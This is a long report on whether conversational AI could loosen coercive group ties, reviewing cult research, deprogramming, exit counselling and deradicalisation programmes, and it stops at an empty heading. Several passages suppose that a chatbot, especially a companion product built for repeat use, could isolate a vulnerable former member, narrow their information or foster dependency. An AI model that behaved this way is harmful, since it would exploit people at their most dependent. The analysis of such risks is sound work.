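# Can conversational AI loosen coercive group ties without becoming a new controlling influence?

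## What is a coercive group tie, and what would make a helper controlling?

A coercive group keeps its members by isolating them, controlling what information they get, and making them dependent on the group and afraid to leave. Cults are the most familiar example, and some extremist movements work in much the same way. Since the 1970s, families, counsellors and governments have tried to bring members out of such groups, often by talking to them. Conversational AI makes a new kind of attempt possible because a chatbot can argue patiently with many people at once, at any hour.

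Whoever talks a person out of a controlling relationship gains influence over that person when they are vulnerable. Someone who has just left may have lost friends, a home and a way of explaining the world, and will tend to lean on whoever is nearest. CIFS's *Understanding high-control groups and coercive relationships* (2026), a handbook from an Australian support organisation for former members and their families, describes a pull after leaving towards "a different group with similar dynamics" as very common. A helper could become the next controlling influence. Any test for control therefore has to work on helpers as well as groups, and building one starts with understanding what holds a member in place.

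### Defining the group

In 1986, the psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West and the psychologist Michael Langone published a much-quoted definition of a cult, which Langone (2005) reprints in *Cult Awareness Groups and NRM Scholars*. The definition has three parts. First, members show great or excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing. Second, the group uses "unethically manipulative techniques of persuasion and control", such as isolation from former friends and family, debilitation, strong group pressure, management of information, suspension of critical judgment, and the promotion of total dependency on the group and fear of leaving it. Third, these techniques serve the leaders' goals, to the actual or possible detriment of members, their families or the community.

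Coercive groups are distinguished mainly by their techniques. Four of these (isolation, control of information, dependency, and fear of leaving) make up the definition given at the start. Devotion is the least useful criterion, because monks and football supporters are also devoted.

The parliament of the Australian state of Victoria narrowed its focus in a similar way during a public inquiry into cults. Freedom for Faith's *Victorian Inquiry into Cults* records that the inquiry began with the West and Langone definition and a caution about the stigma of the word "cult". A critic quoted in The Daily Declaration called the definition "very dubious" and so broad that it could include political parties. Burns (2025), a submission from a member of two new religious movements, linked the inquiry's viewpoint to the International Cultic Studies Association, which Langone used to direct. The final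 report, Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), rejected "cult" as a term for law or policy and chose "coercive high-control group". The committee's chair, Ella George, wrote that the problem is coercion, manipulation and control, not beliefs or strict rules in themselves. This answers the concern about stigma, but the complaint about breadth is harder to answer and applies to any list of controlling behaviours, including the one below.

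### How the tie forms

Hardly anyone sets out to join a coercive group. Langone's account of how people end up in one goes by the name "Deception, Dependency, and Dread", and its opening phase runs roughly as follows:

1. A person at a vulnerable moment meets the group, whose leaders pass themselves off as a benevolent authority able to improve that person's life.
2. The person responds, and feels more secure and more worthwhile. Langone puts some of this down to a kind of placebo effect.
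3. Through sharing exercises, confessions and skilful individual questioning, the leaders learn the recruit's strengths and weaknesses.
4. Members give testimonies, run down rival churches or therapists, and tactfully bring up the recruit's shameful memories. The group's superiority becomes an assumption, inside a belief system that no evidence could count against.
5. The recruit comes to accept that future well-being depends on the group's "change program".
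6. The pressure rises. Leaders wear down the recruit's self-esteem, fill nearly all of the recruit's time with tiring activity, and repeat that only disaster comes of not following the programme. The recruit declares allegiance.

The initial deception matters because each later step depends on an agreement the recruit made on false information. By the end, dependency and dread reinforce each other, since a person who believes the group is the source of all well-being has the most to fear from losing it. Langone offers this as a prototype and stresses that real cases vary. He also notes that clinical knowledge in general is limited because the people who come for counselling are the troubled ones.

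The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave an older account in 1961, based on interviews with people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China. He described eight features of a totalist environment. The most basic is milieu control, which is control over what people can say to and hear from one another, and eventually over what they say to themselves. Others include compulsory confession and stock phrases that cut thinking short. A writer in ICSA Today infers that successful intervention usually involves a breakdown of milieu control, which lets in outside ideas as a reality check. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") who became a counsellor, sorted the techniques into four categories that spell BITE: control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. BITE is useful for recognising what leaders do, but it doesn't explain why a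 member who notices the control would stay.

### Fear and refuge in the same place

Alexandra Stein's account of coercive groups draws partly on her own experience. She spent a decade in The O, a secretive political group in Minneapolis whose leader decided by memo when she could marry, and became a social psychologist after getting out in 1991. Her *How totalism works* starts from attachment theory, the British psychologist John Bowlby's account of why children and adults seek closeness to someone safe when they feel threatened. According to *Unsolvable Fear Trauma and Psychopathology*, attachment in infants is most active when they are stressed or frightened. Ordinarily, the child runs to a parent, the parent gives comfort, and the fear passes.

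If the parent is also what frightens the child, running to the parent brings the child closer to the danger, and running away means losing the only comfort there is, so the child freezes. Attachment researchers call this "fright without solution", and the psychologist Mary Main called the resulting bond disorganised attachment. Stein argues that coercive groups put adults in the same position. Leaders keep members afraid through talk of apocalypse or enemies, humiliation and exhaustion, and present themselves as the only shelter. Because the comfort never quite arrives, the member keeps clinging to them in search of it. The member also loses the ability to think clearly about the relationship, which Stein calls dissociation, and the leaders supply an explanation of the member's own feelings.

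All this depends on the member having no one else to turn to. Stein therefore predicts that coercive groups will interfere with any close relationship they do not control, including friendships between members. In the Newman Tendency, a New York political group she studied for her doctorate, each member had an assigned "friend" whose job was to monitor and criticise them.

Survey answers fit the prediction. For *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom*, Dave, Stein and colleagues (2022) surveyed 105 people about their time in 36 groups. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 71% reported isolation from friends, 56% reported isolation from parents, and 85% said the group controlled whom they could see. Three-quarters faced losing family or friends who stayed when they left. When asked what mattered most for recovery, 87% named family, friends and relationships, and 74%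 named education about coercive control. The respondents chose to answer a survey by a charity that campaigns for a change in the law, and Stein helped write it up. The results therefore cannot show how common such treatment is across all groups, and they are not an independent test of the theory.

If isolation keeps people tied to a coercive group, a safe relationship outside it should loosen the tie, even when nobody mentions doctrine. Stein left The O with two other disaffected members, who could confirm one another's doubts. Masoud Banisadr left the Mojahedin-e-Khalq, an Iranian Marxist-Islamist organisation, after a hospital stay away from its influence. Stein also points to the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which people contradicted what they saw to agree with a unanimous majority. The effect almost vanished when a single person dissented. A VICE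 reporter overheard Stein telling a worried relative that the "number one job" is to stay in contact. CIFS gives families the same advice, and warns that direct attacks on the leader or the beliefs tend to deepen commitment.

Stein's account is plausible, but she is more confident in it than her evidence warrants. It rests largely on interviews and memoirs from people who left, with no comparison to members who had an equally safe friend outside and stayed. Stein also lists other things that lead people to leave, such as prophecies that keep failing, kindness from a supposed enemy, or a demand that goes too far. Marina Ortiz, for example, left the Newman Tendency when its leaders told her to put her child into foster care.

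If a frightened member gets out by attaching to somebody safe, as in Stein's account, that person now holds some of the power the group held. A helper who then keeps the fear alive, for example by dwelling on how dangerous the old group is and how few people understand, recreates some of the conditions that kept the member in the group.

### The quarrel over "brainwashing"

From the 1970s, clinicians and sociologists of religion argued over how much choice a member has left, for long periods without reading each other's work. Parents thought their children's talk sounded rehearsed and blamed "brainwashing", a term from the Korean War. Some had their adult children seized and "deprogrammed" by force. Scholars who saw unfamiliar religions under attack preferred the term "new religious movement" to "cult", and some defended the movements in print.

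The sociologist Eileen Barker, a sceptic about mind control, distinguished it from deception. Victims of mind control, as Langone quotes her, would be incapable of deciding for themselves whether to join. Deceived converts can still decide, although they might have decided otherwise with accurate information, and they frequently leave when they discover the truth. Barker allowed that deception can give a group time for a convert to form strong attachments and so stay. Her 1984 study of the Unification Church in Britain found that most people who attended the movement's workshops never joined, which counts against any irresistible technique. This is good evidence about recruitment, but it is less relevant to what happens to the minority who join and remain for years.

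Clinicians replied that few of them had ever held the robot theory. Langone attributes it to laymen such as the deprogrammer Ted Patrick, and quotes colleagues who were already describing practices in 1979 that "constrict attention, limit personal relationships, and devalue reasoning". He prefers to avoid the word "brainwashing", but thinks it covers a continuum of influence, and that one group's programme may work well where another's fails. The process manipulates choice without abolishing it, which the sociologist Janja Lalich calls "bounded choice". Stein does use the word "brainwashing", but adds in *Political Cults and the Use of Cultic Tactics* (2022), a statement to the congressional committee on the January 6th attack, that this is "not a robotic model" and that people have doubts and get out at different points.

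Unrepresentative samples had contributed to the dispute. In an early survey of 426 former members, 44% came from the Unification Church and about 70% had gone through deprogramming. Langone later surveyed 308 people from 101 groups and found that 60% had left without any outside intervention and only 13% through deprogramming. He concluded that one church's unusually systematic recruitment in California had shaped how people saw all the other groups. He also complained that sociologists generalised just as freely about an "anti-cult movement" with which they had little direct contact.

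Some sociologists also discounted the testimony of former members as "atrocity tales", but in one comparison former members did distinguish between groups. Langone and colleagues asked former members of the International Churches of Christ, former Catholics, and graduates of a student Christian fellowship to rate their old groups on a scale of psychological abuse. If bitterness about a group one has left explained the bad reports, the former Catholics should have rated their church about as badly as former members of the International Churches of Christ rated theirs. Instead, their ratings were several standard deviations lower and well below the cut-off for abuse. Psychiatric Times reports that the scale was itself developed from the answers of former members of cultic groups, and ratings of this kind can't establish how free anyone was.

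The two camps began to talk in the late 1990s, and their remaining disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Both accept that groups deceive members and that attachment keeps people in, but they disagree about how strongly these affect a member's choices. This matters for a helper because someone who thinks that membership has destroyed the power to choose may feel entitled to override a member's refusals. If members are still choosing, but with bad information and few alternatives, the helper's task is to supply information and alternatives and leave the decision to them. The evidence leans towards the view that members still choose, since most members of most groups eventually leave, many without help. Langone admits that there is no adequate explanation for why the others stay.

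### Leaving, believing and two kinds of chatbot

Disengagement means ceasing to take part in a group or its violence, whatever one still believes. Deradicalisation means giving up the beliefs that justify an extremist group or its violence. Either can happen without the other. A militant who stays at home after the birth of a child has disengaged, even while still thinking the cause is just. A member may also stop believing but stay because a husband and two children are in the group. Stein similarly observes that leaders can go on deploying followers who already have doubts. No study of AI dialogue has yet measured whether members of a coercive group leave it, so evidence that a chatbot changed someone's mind should be treated only as evidence about beliefs.

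This report also distinguishes between two kinds of chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is sold for many tasks, while a companion chatbot, such as Replika, Nomi or Character.AI, is sold as a friend or partner. The distinction is based on how the product is sold rather than how it is used, since many people confide in general-purpose chatbots too. It matters because, according to Stein, what loosens a coercive tie is having somebody to turn to when afraid. Companion chatbots are sold for that role by companies with a commercial interest in customers coming back.

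### Five marks of control

British domestic abuse law provides a second way to define control. Government guidance, as quoted by Dave and colleagues, describes controlling behaviour as acts designed to make a person "subordinate and/or dependent", including isolating them from support and removing their means of independence, resistance and escape. The offence covers only intimate and family relationships. Freethinkers International's *MPs ask for action against abuse in high-control religious groups* (2026) reports that the Labour MP Sam Carling asked for the law to cover religious settings in a House of Commons debate on 16 November 2026, and was promised a meeting with the safeguarding minister.

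The guidance overlaps with West and Langone on isolation, dependence and making escape hard. Information management comes from West and Langone and from Lifton. The last mark, hidden purpose, combines the deception in Langone's first step with the clause about leaders' goals.

| Mark | In a coercive group | In a human helper |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a person off from others | Leaders tell members to drop friends who will not join | The helper discourages contact with relatives or other counsellors |
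| Narrowing or distorting information | Leaders forbid outside books and reveal doctrine in stages | The helper passes on only the worst stories about the group |
| Making oneself needed | Leaders stir up fear and offer the only comfort | The helper treats every worry as proof that the client cannot cope alone |
| Penalising departure | Members threaten or shun those who leave | The helper turns cold when the client wants to stop |
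| Hiding whose purpose is served | Members work for a cause and in fact enrich a leader | The helper keeps quiet about a fee, a church or a campaign |

This report assembled the list from the definitions above, but no author proposes these five as a set, and nobody has validated them as a measure. The list leaves out physical debilitation, sexual abuse and forced labour, which show how bad a group has become but which a conversational partner mostly cannot inflict.

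The Victorian critic's complaint applies here too, since a quarantine ward cuts patients off, a gym charges for early cancellation, and every teacher selects the reading. One mark alone proves little. CIFS says the same of its own warning signs and suggests watching what happens when someone asks a sincere question or tries to leave. On similar grounds, it distinguishes coercive groups from armies and strict religious orders, which are open about what they demand and which people can leave. Several marks together, with concealment, make a much stronger case. George's foreword mentions intent as well as behaviour, but intent is not required. A helper who means only good can show all five marks, and so can a machine whose designers did not intend it to control anyone.

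Suppose a man tells his sister that he is about to move into a house run by his meditation group. She says she thinks it is a mistake, shows him a newspaper report on the group's finances, suggests he ask the group about it, and tells him he is welcome for dinner on Sundays whatever he decides. She is influencing him, perhaps a lot. Now suppose she instead tells him that all his friends are complicit, hides the group's reply to the newspaper, says nobody else will ever look after him as she does, and warns that he will not see his nephews again if he moves. She does not mention that she needs his share of the rent. She may be right about the group in both cases, but only the first conversation leaves him able to check.

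## What did deprogramming and exit counselling achieve?

In the early 1970s, American parents whose grown-up children had joined a new religious group could sometimes visit and talk to them. Henrietta Crampton, who founded one of the first parents' organisations, told Langone that many of the young people left after such visits. She said the groups then restricted contact and monitored any they still allowed, and some parents turned to trickery and force. If this one campaigner's recollection is right, ordinary conversation was getting people out before any parents tried abduction.

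### Ted Patrick's method

Ted Patrick was a community relations official under California governor Ronald Reagan and had no training in psychology. He began looking into the Children of God, a Christian sect, after its members tried to convert his son and nephew. He concluded that such groups "programmed" their converts and that somebody had to break the programming by force. In 1971 he coined the word "deprogramming" for this. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) is the fullest history of what followed. Kent is a sociologist, but Szimhart worked as a deprogrammer and then as an exit counsellor, so the article is partly an insider's defence.

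In a forcible deprogramming, parents and hired deprogrammers grabbed the member and drove them to a prearranged place, such as a cabin or motel room. They kept the member there and sometimes held down anyone who fought or tried to escape. They then argued with the member, pointing out contradictions in the group's doctrine and conduct, insulting its leader, and often reading aloud from the Bible, especially passages about false messiahs. *Deprogramming* (Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall, 1977) reports that this often took several days, although one father was relieved that his daughter needed only 12 hours.

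Deprogramming depended on the member arguing back. Some stayed silent, and Hare Krishna devotees could chant instead. A leader of the parents' movement told Shupe and colleagues that early deprogrammers would throw a silent member down, and might slap him, until he talked. The leader thought there was still too much physical abuse, but also said, "You have to force somebody to listen."

Nobody knows how typical the violence was, because no one surveyed deprogrammers' methods systematically. A forged manual made this harder to judge. It was dedicated to Patrick and circulated in several countries in 1976 and 1977, with instructions to withhold food and sleep from captives, strip them to shame them, and have sex with them. Papers the FBI seized in 1977 link the manual to Scientology's intelligence office. The American Civil Liberties Union took it to be genuine, and it appeared in the information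 booklet for the union's conference on deprogramming. A month later the union passed a resolution condemning deprogramming.

At the other extreme, Dubrow-Eichel's study of a Hare Krishna member's five-day deprogramming found a brief moment of coercion at the start and no violence. Even if the talk is gentle, a conversation that starts with force isn't voluntary. Kent and Szimhart think this pattern of brief coercion without violence was quite common, but they have no figures either.

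### How the practice ended in North America

At first the courts helped. A conservatorship puts an adult under a guardian's control and was meant for people who could not look after themselves. Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly granted temporary ones to worried parents, sometimes in hearings where nobody represented the member. The Freedom of Thought Foundation in Arizona used these orders to remove more than 70 people from their groups in slightly over a year.

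In 1977 a California appeal court overturned a set of conservatorships in *Katz v. Superior Court* and set strict criteria for new ones. Judges elsewhere became more cautious, and parents then lobbied for new laws. *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants* (Giambalvo, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), a code of conduct for exit counsellors, records in its preface that New York's legislature twice passed a conservatorship bill, but the governor vetoed it both times. Langone, although a critic of cults, thinks it fortunate that such bills failed, because the potential for abuse was too great.

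The medical case for these orders was also weak. Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, interviewed and tested 50 current and former members who had contacted them about deprogramming. They found no evidence of insanity or mental illness in the legal sense. People who seek out a psychiatrist about deprogramming are an unusual sample, but the finding does not support the idea that members in general were incompetent.

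Criminal law restrained deprogrammers less than one might expect. Patrick went to jail more than once, but deprogrammers sometimes won acquittal with a "necessity" defence, which holds that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. One judge accepted this defence from Patrick after he tried to deprogram Henrietta Crampton's daughter, Kathy, who fled back to her commune within days. In 1993 an Idaho jury acquitted Szimhart on similar grounds.

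A civil suit ended deprogramming. In January 1991 the deprogrammer Rick Ross failed to get a young man, Jason Scott, to leave his group. Scott's mother had got Ross's name from a contact person for the Cult Awareness Network, the main parents' organisation. The criminal case against Ross failed, but Scott, represented by a prominent Scientologist's law firm, sued both him and the network. The jury held the network responsible, although its board had banned officers and staff from involuntary deprogramming in 1988. The $1.8 million judgment bankrupted the network. Scott later settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's time as a consultant.

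By then many practitioners had moved away from force for other reasons. In 1980 a group of former Unification Church members working as deprogrammers, including Steven Hassan, was already asking colleagues which methods were ethical. Several counsellors took degrees in psychology or social work, and involvement in violence would have endangered their professional standing. Some members had also now spent decades in their groups, so a quick intervention was unlikely to work on them.

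### What the exit figures can show

Langone cites two studies, and both put the exit rate after deprogramming at about 60%. One, by the sociologist David Bromley in 1988, examined the Unification Church. For the other, his own 1984 study, Langone printed a questionnaire in a periodical for people worried about cults, and 94 parents replied. Of the 62 forced deprogrammings they described, 39 (63%) got the member out and 23 ended with a return to the group, though six of those 23 members left later. Taking other reports into account, Langone estimated that between a quarter and a third of forced deprogrammings fail.

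Readers of such a periodical are not typical parents. One in six of the deprogrammings had led to a lawsuit, which Langone himself thought far too high to be representative. A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group for either rate. Members regularly left these groups on their own, and Shupe and colleagues quote a 1976 magazine report that many in the Unification Church "simply walk away". The effect of deprogramming is the number of people who left after it minus the number of them who would have left anyway.

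That difference depends on the period measured. Few members would have left on their own in any given week, so a 60% exit rate after about a week of argument probably means that deprogramming made many members leave sooner. Over five years, the difference could be small. Deprogrammers may also have seized some people who were about to leave.

The early survey with many Unification Church respondents gave families more encouraging results. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, the writers who ran it, reported in 1982 that 71% of the cases involved deprogramming and about 40% involved abduction. Respondents who had been deprogrammed reported taking an average of 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others, and less than half as many long-term effects. According to Kent and Szimhart, parents took this as scientific proof that deprogramming worked. Deprogramming was much less common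 in Langone's later survey, in which only 13% had left that way and 60% had left unaided.

Both surveys used snowball sampling, in which researchers find people through other people's contacts. Conway and Siegelman's respondents had closer ties to the parents' organisations, which is where families met deprogrammers. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter:

- A group has 1,000 members. Deprogrammers seize 100 of them, and 60 leave.
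- Of the other 900, 540 leave. That is also 60%, so deprogramming has made no difference.
- A survey goes out through the parents' organisations. It reaches 50 of the 60 people who left after deprogramming, but only 20 of the 540 who left without it.
- Of the 70 people who answer, 50 have gone through deprogramming, which is 71%.

The survey would therefore produce Conway and Siegelman's percentage even if the intervention had no effect. It also leaves out everyone still in the group, including the 40 people whose deprogramming failed. Because it sampled only people who had left, it can describe how they left but can't show what made them leave.

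The recovery times have the same defect, because they leave out people who went back to the group after a bad deprogramming. Ungerleider and Wellisch also found that length of membership differed between members who returned after deprogramming, those who left after it and those who left without it. If deprogrammers mostly reached recent converts, a shorter recovery after deprogramming might only reflect less time in the group.

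Failed deprogramming could make matters worse. Some parents in Langone's 1984 survey said their relationship with their child had seriously deteriorated, and one said the group had treated her son as a hero for resisting. Groups warned members to expect persecution, and an abduction confirmed the warning. Langone remembers former Unification Church members saying that the church had told them to injure themselves if seized, so that they would be taken to a hospital, where fellow members could fetch them. Only seven parents in his survey thought deprogramming had done more harm than leaving the child in the group, but most of the parents surveyed had presumably chosen deprogramming.

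### Exit counselling, step by step

Exit counsellors argued with group members as deprogrammers had, but without using force. In 1993 an Australian named Rick Larsen hired Szimhart and a colleague, Patrick Ryan, to talk to his wife of more than 20 years. Helen Larsen had become devoted to a small American group called the Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission, changed her name to Xanthe, and moved more than 2,000 miles from home. The intervention succeeded, and the couple later published a book about it, which Kent and Szimhart consider perhaps the only first-hand account of the whole process.

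Exit counselling usually starts when a relative calls a counsellor. The counsellor asks how the member has changed since joining the group, and should go no further without evidence that the group is doing harm. If there is, the counsellor spends two or more days teaching the family about the group and techniques of manipulation. Relatives who communicate badly may get counselling themselves. The family also plans how to invite the member to a meeting.

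In an open approach, the family asks the member to talk to a counsellor or former member, and the counselling goes ahead only if the member agrees. Sometimes the family announces the meeting shortly before the counsellors arrive, which gives the member little time to think. In a covert approach, a counsellor "casually" meets the member at a social event, strikes up a relationship and steers the conversation towards the group. Kent and Szimhart treat all of these as voluntary because the member can end the discussion at any time.

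The conversations take up to three or four days. The counsellor presents the membership as a family problem and asks the member to review information that may help everyone understand it. Some of this information is about manipulation in general, and the rest is internal documents, videos and press reports about the member's group and its leader. A former member often takes part, to answer questions about the leader and to show by example that people who leave do not come to harm. Many members start defensive, then begin to ask questions and admit doubts they could not raise inside the group.

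Counsellors value the member's freedom to stop the conversation partly for legal reasons, but also because they hope that a member who controls it will begin to feel in control of other things. If the member decides to stay in the group, the team accepts this. A member who decides to leave gets advice on coping outside and may have follow-up sessions or spend one to three weeks at a residential centre for former members.

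Practitioners disagree about how much to do beyond providing information. Some supply facts and try not to influence what the member does with them. Hassan's Strategic Interaction Approach also addresses the member's family relationships, sense of identity and fears. This may well help a frightened person more than facts alone, but it also gives the counsellor far more influence.

### The practitioners' code

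In 1996 Carol Giambalvo, Joseph Kelly, Patrick Ryan and Madeleine Tobias published the code mentioned above. They preferred to call themselves "thought reform consultants", partly because anyone could claim to be an exit counsellor. A consultant who signs up to the code agrees, among other things, to:

- end the consultation at once if anyone restrains the client or prevents them from leaving, unless there is legal permission to do so
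- tell the client the purposes, goals, procedures and limits of the work at or before the start
- encourage clients to direct themselves, without making decisions for them or creating "a future dependency on the consultant"
- avoid hypnosis and similar techniques unless the client gives fully informed consent
- keep personal needs and any religious, political or business interests out of the relationship
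- keep records confidential and have no sexual contact with clients
- give potential clients a written schedule of fees, and neither offer nor accept payment for referrals.

This is a good code, but it has gaps. The family is the client at first, and the member becomes the main client only when the intervention begins. A counsellor can therefore spend days learning about a member who doesn't know this is happening. As Kent and Szimhart point out, the code has no rule that a consultant who finds a person locked up must call the police. The code binds only those who sign it, and the signatories' main sanction against others was to stop referring families to them.

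Critics had asked for much more. In 1992 William Alnor and Ronald Enroth, two evangelical writers on cults, looked into about 15 leading exit counsellors for the journal of the Christian Research Institute. They thought only a few showed integrity and ethical concern, and described the field as secretive, overpriced and without enforceable standards. They called fees of over $20,000 a case "not unusual". Langone and a co-author replied in the same journal a year later that exit counselling typically cost $2,000 to $4,000. Alnor and Enroth also complained that some evangelical counsellors thought it unethical to teach members correct doctrine. Those counsellors were surely right, because a helper who is really after a convert has a purpose of their own.

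### Did the helpers use the methods they condemned?

Shupe and colleagues compared deprogramming to exorcism. In both, the helper attributes what the person says to an outside force, so overriding the person counts as setting them free, and people who have gone through the process often become its most eager practitioners. Shupe and colleagues also reconstructed the parents' reasoning: my child has joined a strange religion, only strange people would choose it, my child is not strange, so someone must have tricked or brainwashed my child. Their most damaging point was that they knew of few if any reliable reports of new religions abducting and restraining recruits, while accounts of deprogramming were full of abduction and restraint.

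Deprogrammers replied that the group had already used deception and exhaustion to take away the member's power to choose, and that a few days of force restored it. They denied replacing the old beliefs with new ones. Kent and Szimhart add that sociologists treated the harshest cases as typical, that most deprogrammers preferred dialogue, and that some tired members caught up on their rest. Their complaint about exaggeration is reasonable, but it doesn't justify holding an adult captive. Under the deprogrammers' theory, a member who refuses to listen is showing the effects of programming, so only the answer the captors want can end the session.

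The five marks of control separate the two practices fairly well.

| Mark | Deprogramming | Exit counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a person off from others | Captors keep the member away from the group | Talks take place away from the group, but the member can go back |
| Narrowing or distorting information | The member hears the case against the group, often with insults | Critical material dominates, but the member can check it |
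| Making oneself needed | Possible, but poorly documented | The code forbids creating dependency |
| Penalising departure | The member cannot leave | The member can stop at any time |
| Hiding whose purpose is served | The aim is plain once the member is captive, but families may use trickery to get them there | Open meetings disclose the aim, while covert ones hide it |

Deprogramming fails badly on isolation and departure. Exit counselling does well when the counsellor is open about it, but covert meetings are its weakest point. Pretending to be a fellow guest at a party is hard to reconcile with the code's rule that counsellors state their goals at the start, and the freedom to stop means less to someone who doesn't know the counselling has begun. In 1983 Victor Paul Wierwille, leader of The Way International, complained that parents were now tricking their children into talking to deprogrammers.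 He had a strong motive to discredit the practice, but Kent and Szimhart's account of covert meetings partly supports his complaint.

The code requires consultants to be as unbiased and factual as possible when they inform the public or colleagues, but it has no equally plain rule about what they show a group member. A consultant could therefore keep every promise about consent and still give the member one-sided information.

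### How good is the evidence for exit counselling?

The preface to the code says that by the mid-1980s many people considered exit counselling at least as effective as deprogramming and much less risky. The lower risk is easy to believe, but the figures behind the claim about effectiveness are very weak. One exit counsellor estimated his own success rate at 75% to 80%. In 1984 Dubrow-Eichel and two colleagues counted 10 successes in 15 cases, but they did not separate exit counselling from deprogramming. Even if those 15 cases had been a random sample, the true success rate could have been anywhere from roughly 40% to 85%.

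Selection could also make exit counselling look more effective than it is, because it goes ahead only with people who are willing to talk, some of whom must already have doubts. Kent and Szimhart admitted in 2002 that researchers had "only the vaguest ideas" about what makes an intervention succeed. Counsellors made research harder by keeping some of their methods secret so that groups could not prepare members against them. Perhaps half a dozen people in North America did the work full-time.

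No study since 2020 seems to compare members who received exit counselling with similar members who did not. *Cultic Abuse Recovery*, a review of counselling for people who have already left, reports that no single treatment exists even for them. Suzanne Newcombe, in the Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult*, also tells relatives to stay in contact, and suggests asking specific questions and not calling the group a cult. In a study of families that she cites, people who eventually left said that close family bonds outside the group had been important. This fits Stein's account, although the evidence again comes from people who left.

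Patrick Ryan and Joe Kelly, who helped write the code, now focus on family relationships. *Cult mediation with Patrick Ryan and Joe Kelly* (Evans, 2026) describes them as offering mediation between families and relatives who have joined worrying groups. Exit counselling has always combined information with a family waiting outside the group, and nobody has tested which matters more. A chatbot could supply the information at almost no cost. If the family matters more, the limited results of exit counselling are a poor guide to what a chatbot could achieve alone.

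Others borrowed from this field despite the thin evidence. According to ICSA's *Lessons from adjacent fields*, the scholar Tore Bjørgo was inspired by cultic studies when he designed an exit programme for extremists in Norway, one of the first in Europe.

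## Do deradicalisation programmes work?

In February 1995, police in Oslo raided a hangout called Nationalist House after people inside started shooting at anti-racist protesters, and arrested 78 members of far-right groups. Most were very young, and their parents did not know they belonged. Some of these parents turned to a local police unit for help and formed support networks, and within months almost all of their children had left the groups. Daugherty (2019) describes the case in *Deradicalization and Disengagement* but found no exact numbers, and no figures for children whose parents did not join the networks.

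The parents then went to Tore Bjørgo, who began building a formal programme with the same police officers in 1996. Bjørgo thought that people often join extremist groups for reasons other than ideology and adopt extremist views as a result. If so, a programme should not start by attacking those views. "Deradicalisation programme" is still the usual name for all such schemes, including many that aim only at disengagement.

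### From first contact to exit

Exit Sweden, which former neo-Nazis founded in 1998, helps people leave the extreme right. It is part of Fryshuset, a large youth centre in Stockholm. Nearly all of Exit's coaches have left the extreme right or a criminal gang. Christensen (2015), in *When Good Intentions Are Not Enough*, describes the work in detail, drawing on two months of fieldwork there in 2012 and interviews with 15 clients and staff.

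Most clients get in touch themselves, though youth workers, police officers, teachers and relatives refer some. In the first conversation the coach looks for a doubt that the caller can't voice inside the movement, where doubters count as a security risk. If a caller wonders whether the struggle is getting anywhere, a coach whom Christensen calls Jeff recalls that 15 years earlier his own leaders also said they were gaining ground, but he doesn't tell the caller to leave.

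Two coaches then meet the person for an assessment. They ask about threats from the group, drugs and alcohol, psychological problems, and friends or relatives outside. Above all, they try to judge how much the person wants to leave. The whole staff then discusses the case, and insiders' knowledge helps. At one meeting, a former gang member could tell from a candidate's rank in his gang that he was probably not dealing drugs.

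For the next few months coach and client mostly do ordinary things together, such as lifting weights or going to the supermarket. One client took six months to ask Jeff what he thought about anything, and until then Jeff hardly tried to change him. Some clients need to learn basic skills. One had spent his whole life in institutions and didn't know how to go into a shop. Jeff took another to a crowded restaurant in central Stockholm. The man froze, so Jeff pretended not to know where the cutlery was and showed him how to ask.

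Jeff avoids arguing about ideology. In his experience, clients deny the Holocaust partly to infuriate the listener, and anyone who responds to the provocation loses control of the conversation. He talks instead about rude passengers on the underground, or about how his girlfriend wants to clean the flat after two days while he notices the dirt after two weeks. He uses these examples to show that people have different standards and nobody can force one standard on everyone, which is also an argument against Nazism. Christensen writes in a shorter account that mentors help clients work out what is right or wrong rather than telling them.

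This is still persuasion, and fairly artful, since Jeff deliberately keeps his own convictions vague. But Exit's clients know what it is for, unlike a group member whom an exit counsellor "casually" befriends at a party.

The end of the process is the least clear part. A colleague of Jeff's wondered about one very violent client, "when will this treatment end?" Coaches encourage clients to find new friends and interests. They also introduce them to other staff, partly because two former neo-Nazis can get stuck talking about the past. Some cases fail. A 14-year-old boy kept boasting that he could become a leader like Hitler, until Jeff lost patience and answered him harshly. The boy broke off contact and stayed in the movement.

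### More formal programmes

Many government schemes use case management, in which a worker or team coordinates several kinds of help for one person. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) divides it into six stages: identification, assessment, planning, delivery, monitoring and exit. Britain's case-managed scheme, Channel, is part of Prevent, the government's programme to stop people becoming terrorists. A panel drawn from several public agencies decides who needs support. Of 6,406 referrals in the year to March 2022, only 23% reached a panel.

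A plan may include a mentor, help with education, work or housing, family support, religious or ideological advice, and treatment for mental illness. The Netherlands offers up to 50 kinds of help. Agencies often discuss a case before anyone works with the person, in some places without the person's knowledge. Exit counselling had the same weakness when counsellors spent days with the family before meeting the person.

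How much programmes argue about belief varies a good deal by country. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan built theirs around religious discussion. Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes*, interviewed 12 practitioners in Europe and North America, who mostly avoided theology because they were unsure how far they could interfere with a client's freedom of religion. They brought in a cleric when a case called for it, but they talked at length themselves about why the client had joined and what life in the group had been like. One former Islamic State member awaiting trial contacted a programme because she wanted to talk to someone who already knew what the organisation was.

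Maiberg's practitioners found that most clients also needed psychological help. Some had untreated trauma from rape, domestic violence or bullying before they joined, and others were struggling with violence they had seen or committed as members. Some practitioners referred these clients to a therapist, and those with the right training treated them themselves. One also ran group therapy for parents whose children had gone abroad to fight or might do so.

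Exit Sweden is unusual because it works with people who are not in custody. *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* reviews 34 programmes. Of these, 24 were for people in custody, and only five of those 24 clearly offered help after release.

### What the reviews found

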